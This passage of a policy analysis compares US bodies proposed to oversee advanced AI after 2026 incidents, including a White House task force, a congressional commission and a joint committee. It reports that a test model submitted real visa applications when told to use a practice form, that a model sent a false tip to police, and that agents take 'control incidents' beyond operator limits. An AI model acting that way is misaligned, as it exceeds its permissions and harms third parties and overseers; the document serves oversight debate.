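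Ferguson's two roles could discourage companies from being frank, because if OpenAI tells the task force about a new failure, it is also telling the man investigating its earlier ones.

The task force can meet in private, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't cover groups made up entirely of federal employees. If Sacks no longer holds a federal job, someone could challenge that exemption in court.

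### The first seven weeks

The task force took its first action before it had formally met. Anthropic disclosed in October that it had told a test model to fill in a practice copy of a State Department form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

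That episode led to the task force's first "action", as Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force's leaders told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." They did not say what would happen to companies that did not comply.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members adopted the charter at their first official meeting, on October 15, which started the 120 days. They also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on three kinds of risk: attacks on computer systems and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability", which covers keeping AI systems under human control. The council is a standing board with outside members,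 so unlike the task force it has to follow the rules on public meetings. The task force will need the report well before February to be able to use it.

Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took charge of a working group on the accord. Michael was assigned to build a system that companies would use to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

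The most detailed guidance on reporting came from three agencies that employ technical specialists. The day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. As Hoefer explains, they defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition includes incidents that harm nobody outside the company, but excludes those in which an attacker tricked the agent into acting. The visa applications seem to meet this definition.

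The agencies also defined a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one, and set up channels for reporting both incidents and near misses. They advised companies to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, work out what caused each incident, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. If companies had done this before the summer, investigators could compare the incidents now. The guidance is voluntary, so the companies with the weakest controls are the least likely to follow it.

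Hoefer sees a difficulty in asking companies for frank reports. Such a report would show when engineers knew about a problem and which safeguards failed, and a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it against the company.

An order to report incidents immediately also does little if a company is slow to notice them. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about a delay of roughly two months. Such an order would have removed only the last few days of that delay. Rules on monitoring would have mattered more.

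In mid-November the task force switched from threats to incentives. It urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for the next 12 months if they voluntarily report critical security incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the website of the software company Emergent. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, also covered the recommendations, according to Newsroom America. The change is a sensible response to the danger Hoefer described. But federal agencies cannot promise that state officials or private plaintiffs won't sue, and a company that plans several years ahead may not trust a one-year promise.

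Michael was still working on the reporting system that month. On November 30, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out.

On December 3, day 49, the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). This is more than California's AI law requires, and the public can check on January 1 whether the companies have done it. The government still has no penalty for companies that miss the deadline, and companies will choose and pay their own auditors.

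In a nine-page memo published the same day, Justice Department officials wrote that they would not be a "general regulator" of AI but would prosecute misconduct that involves it (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). They cited the accord's statement that companies should have rigorous internal controls and quickly find and fix problems. The accord may therefore carry more weight than its wording suggests, because a prosecutor could ask why a company fell short of it.

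### Who tests the models

The task force depends on other officials for technical knowledge. Clayton and Ferguson are lawyers, Michael was an executive at Uber and Kupor was a venture capitalist. The people who test models work at the NSA and at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute.

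Both rely on companies' goodwill. In June, Trump signed an order asking developers to give agencies and selected private partners access to their most advanced models for 30 days before release (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA decides which models the order covers. A company can refuse, but testers with 30 days of access can learn much more about a model than a panel that has to rely on the company's description.

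The Commerce Department center is supposed to be independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's staff had started answering informally to a White House office. Officials there might only want results sooner. But if a test shows that a new model is dangerous, they could soften the finding before anyone outside the government saw it, and they work for an administration that has promised to prevent overregulation. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the center to send its results to the relevant committees when it sends them to the White House.

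### Letting the industry write the standards

The accord encourages the companies to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, thinks Clayton will probably let them create a self-regulatory organization, which writes rules for its own members. As chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Clayton oversaw one such organization, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers. *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, is mostly about how to keep self-regulation from serving only the companies.

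Nguyen worries most that whoever sets the standards decides what safety means. He expects that the six companies, left alone, would measure whether a model can develop AI by itself, how much it can do in hacking, biology and chemistry, and how well people can control it. Security officials would also want to know whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups would want to know whether it leaks personal information. He therefore wants a national laboratory or similar research center to represent the security agencies when the companies choose their tests, and a public interest organization to argue for attention to harms such as those to children.

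He also doubts that the public or American allies would accept rules made by six companies. FINRA, by contrast, has thousands of members and a board that includes independent directors. Nguyen would open the new body to government laboratories, public interest groups, and banks and health care companies that use AI. If the companies rejected these members' advice, the members could say so publicly or appeal to an official chosen by the task force. Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests models, could comment too.

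Nguyen wants agreed procedures for notifying the government of major incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. His last two concerns are competition with China and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) lists a dialogue between the United States and China among his priorities. Incident reports from six American companies would provide little information about a model that other people had downloaded and changed.

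The nuclear utilities' safety institute shows that companies can police each other, but it had the NRC behind it, which could shut down a plant. FINRA also has a federal regulator above it, and most brokers cannot legally do business without joining. An AI body would have no regulator with comparable powers behind it, and Microsoft and Amazon have already shown that a large company can stay out. Nguyen expects the task force to consider whether new orders or laws are needed to back up such a body. Without them, his appeals official would have little power beyond raising objections.

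### A commission with six months

Baird proposed her commission on October 23. Congress would create it and give it six months to deliver an initial report. Its members would include leaders of the congressional committees for technology, commerce and national security, former officials, independent specialists, and people from public interest groups and private companies, including AI developers.

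She would have them answer four questions. What is the federal government's role, which capabilities does it have or urgently need, and what emergency action can it take in the meantime? What duties should companies that build or use AI have, and how should those duties be enforced? How should developers, agencies and allies share information? Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

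Baird wants a commission because she thinks Congress is unprepared and far from agreeing with the president on the government's role. On a commission, legislators, specialists and company representatives could explore their disagreements and learn from each other before anyone had to vote. But she wants the government to require both independent reviewers inside the companies and safety reviews by the government right away.

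Her historical examples are weaker than her argument. The Aspin-Brown Commission scored below the median in Tama's ratings, and the 9/11 Commission took far longer than six months. The better example is a private task force that the Markle Foundation convened in April 2002, when Baird led it. By her account, the task force produced a plan for sharing intelligence about terrorism within six months, and agencies began to follow it long before the 9/11 Commission finished. She was praising her own work, but the timing matters because the group did not wait for Congress to start.

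A private panel could do the same for AI and begin this winter. But it would have no right to see companies' test results, whereas Markle's experts were mainly proposing a better way to share information the government already held.

Baird hoped the new Congress would be ready to act by spring. If her six-month deadline ran from the day she wrote, the initial report would be due in late April 2027, which leaves no time to pass a law, appoint members or hire staff. If Congress created the commission in January, took six months to set it up, as often happens, and counted the deadline from the first meeting, the report would arrive in January 2028. She doesn't say who would choose the members, when the six months would start or whether the commission could issue subpoenas, and these details would largely determine whether it could meet her schedule.

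### A committee of legislators

Baird is a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute that has also made a different proposal. That proposal, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*, addresses one danger, automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Each generation could then arrive before people have finished checking the last. The center considers the threat "time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively".

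A joint select committee is a temporary committee of senators and representatives. The two houses can create one by concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature. Democrats, who will control both houses from January, could therefore create one without the approval of Trump, who opposes heavy regulation. Senators in the minority could delay the resolution by refusing to end debate. The committee could bring together members of the many committees that now share responsibility for AI, and its members could introduce their own bills, as the legislators on the Solarium commission did.

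The record of such committees is discouraging. In August 2011 Congress created one to reduce the federal deficit, with six members from each party, and promised to vote on its bill without amendments. That was a much stronger commitment than most commissions get, but the members gave up that November without agreeing on a bill. Congress created two more in 2018, one on pensions and one on its own budget process, and neither led to a law.

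Those committees dealt with money, on which the parties had fixed positions. Opinions on AI may be less settled. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19. According to Wheatley, they plan to propose bills and to bring in developers, independent experts and officials for quick briefings after major incidents. A caucus is an informal group and cannot compel anyone to attend, but its members could form the core of a joint committee with that power.

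### How the three bodies compare

| | Super Intelligence Force | Baird's commission | Joint select committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Officials who answer to the president | Mixed, with some seats for AI developers | Legislators from both parties |
| Expertise | Borrowed from the NSA, the Commerce Department and the science advisers | Some members would be specialists | Depends on its staff and witnesses |
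| Access to company information | Voluntary early access to models, and the FTC's legal demands | Whatever companies volunteer, unless Congress adds subpoena power | Subpoenas, if both houses grant them |
| Speed | Report due about February 12, 2027 | Six months, plus time to pass a law and start up | Could start soon after both houses agree |
| Power to act | Members can use their agencies' existing powers | Advice only | Can draft a bill, which both houses and normally the president must approve |

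The task force has the fastest schedule and the best access to models, but it is the least independent. Its lack of independence matters most for questions about the government, such as whether its testers are good enough or whether the president's policy is too lenient. Clayton and his colleagues cannot easily criticize decisions that they or their employer made, much as the NRC's own task force left the agency's failings for outsiders to examine in 1979.

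The commission Baird describes would give AI developers seats on a body that helps decide their own legal duties. The AI commission of 2018 drew criticism for a similar arrangement. Baird's commission could be more credible if Congress kept the companies' representatives from dominating it. A joint committee has no seats for companies, though they and campaign groups can still lobby and donate to its members.

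Congress could combine these options by requiring the task force to give its incident reports and the science advisers' study to a commission or a joint committee. That body could then begin with evidence officials have already collected. The new Congress will meet about six weeks before the task force's deadline, so it could ask for those papers before the task force's members disperse.

### Legislating without a study

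Some advocates think Congress already knows enough to legislate. On September 16, about two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders. The signers included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked Congress to let the government set binding safety standards for advanced AI, to require independent audits, and to leave states free to pass stricter rules.

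They argued that the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts had shown how serious the risk was. Neither the public nor lawmakers can tell what unreleased models can do, or whether companies follow their own safety commitments. Voluntary agreements help, but companies decide how far the agreements go. The accord that followed did not fix this, since its signers promised independent evaluations but accepted no penalty for skipping them.

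Americans for Responsible Innovation later proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This would give the government information about the danger that worries the Center for American Progress, without waiting for a committee to study it.

Opponents of new rules fear that the United States would fall behind its rivals. Frances Townsend, who as President George W. Bush's adviser pushed agencies to carry out a commission's advice on intelligence, wants the government to use the task force to win, according to RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026). Supporters of regulation also have reason to hesitate. A hasty law could define dangerous models by a measure that soon goes out of date, and NIST, where the government's testing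 began, writes voluntary standards and is not a regulator.

Even if Congress passed a law telling an agency to set binding standards, the agency would need experts to decide which test results should stop a release. Writing such rules can be slow. The Treasury, for example, needed more than 14 months to finish its rules on investment in Chinese AI. This is a reason to pass the law early, since the technical work could then begin while a commission was still being set up. It is also a reason to leave the thresholds out of the statute, so that the agency can change them.

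Baird and the organizations behind the September letter both want independent reviewers at the companies now, but they disagree on whether Congress should wait for a commission's report before deciding who sets the standards. Mandatory reporting of incidents in which AI systems escape their operators' control doesn't depend on that choice. It would pass the test that the NRC's engineers used in 1979, since no later finding is likely to show that the government should know less about such incidents.
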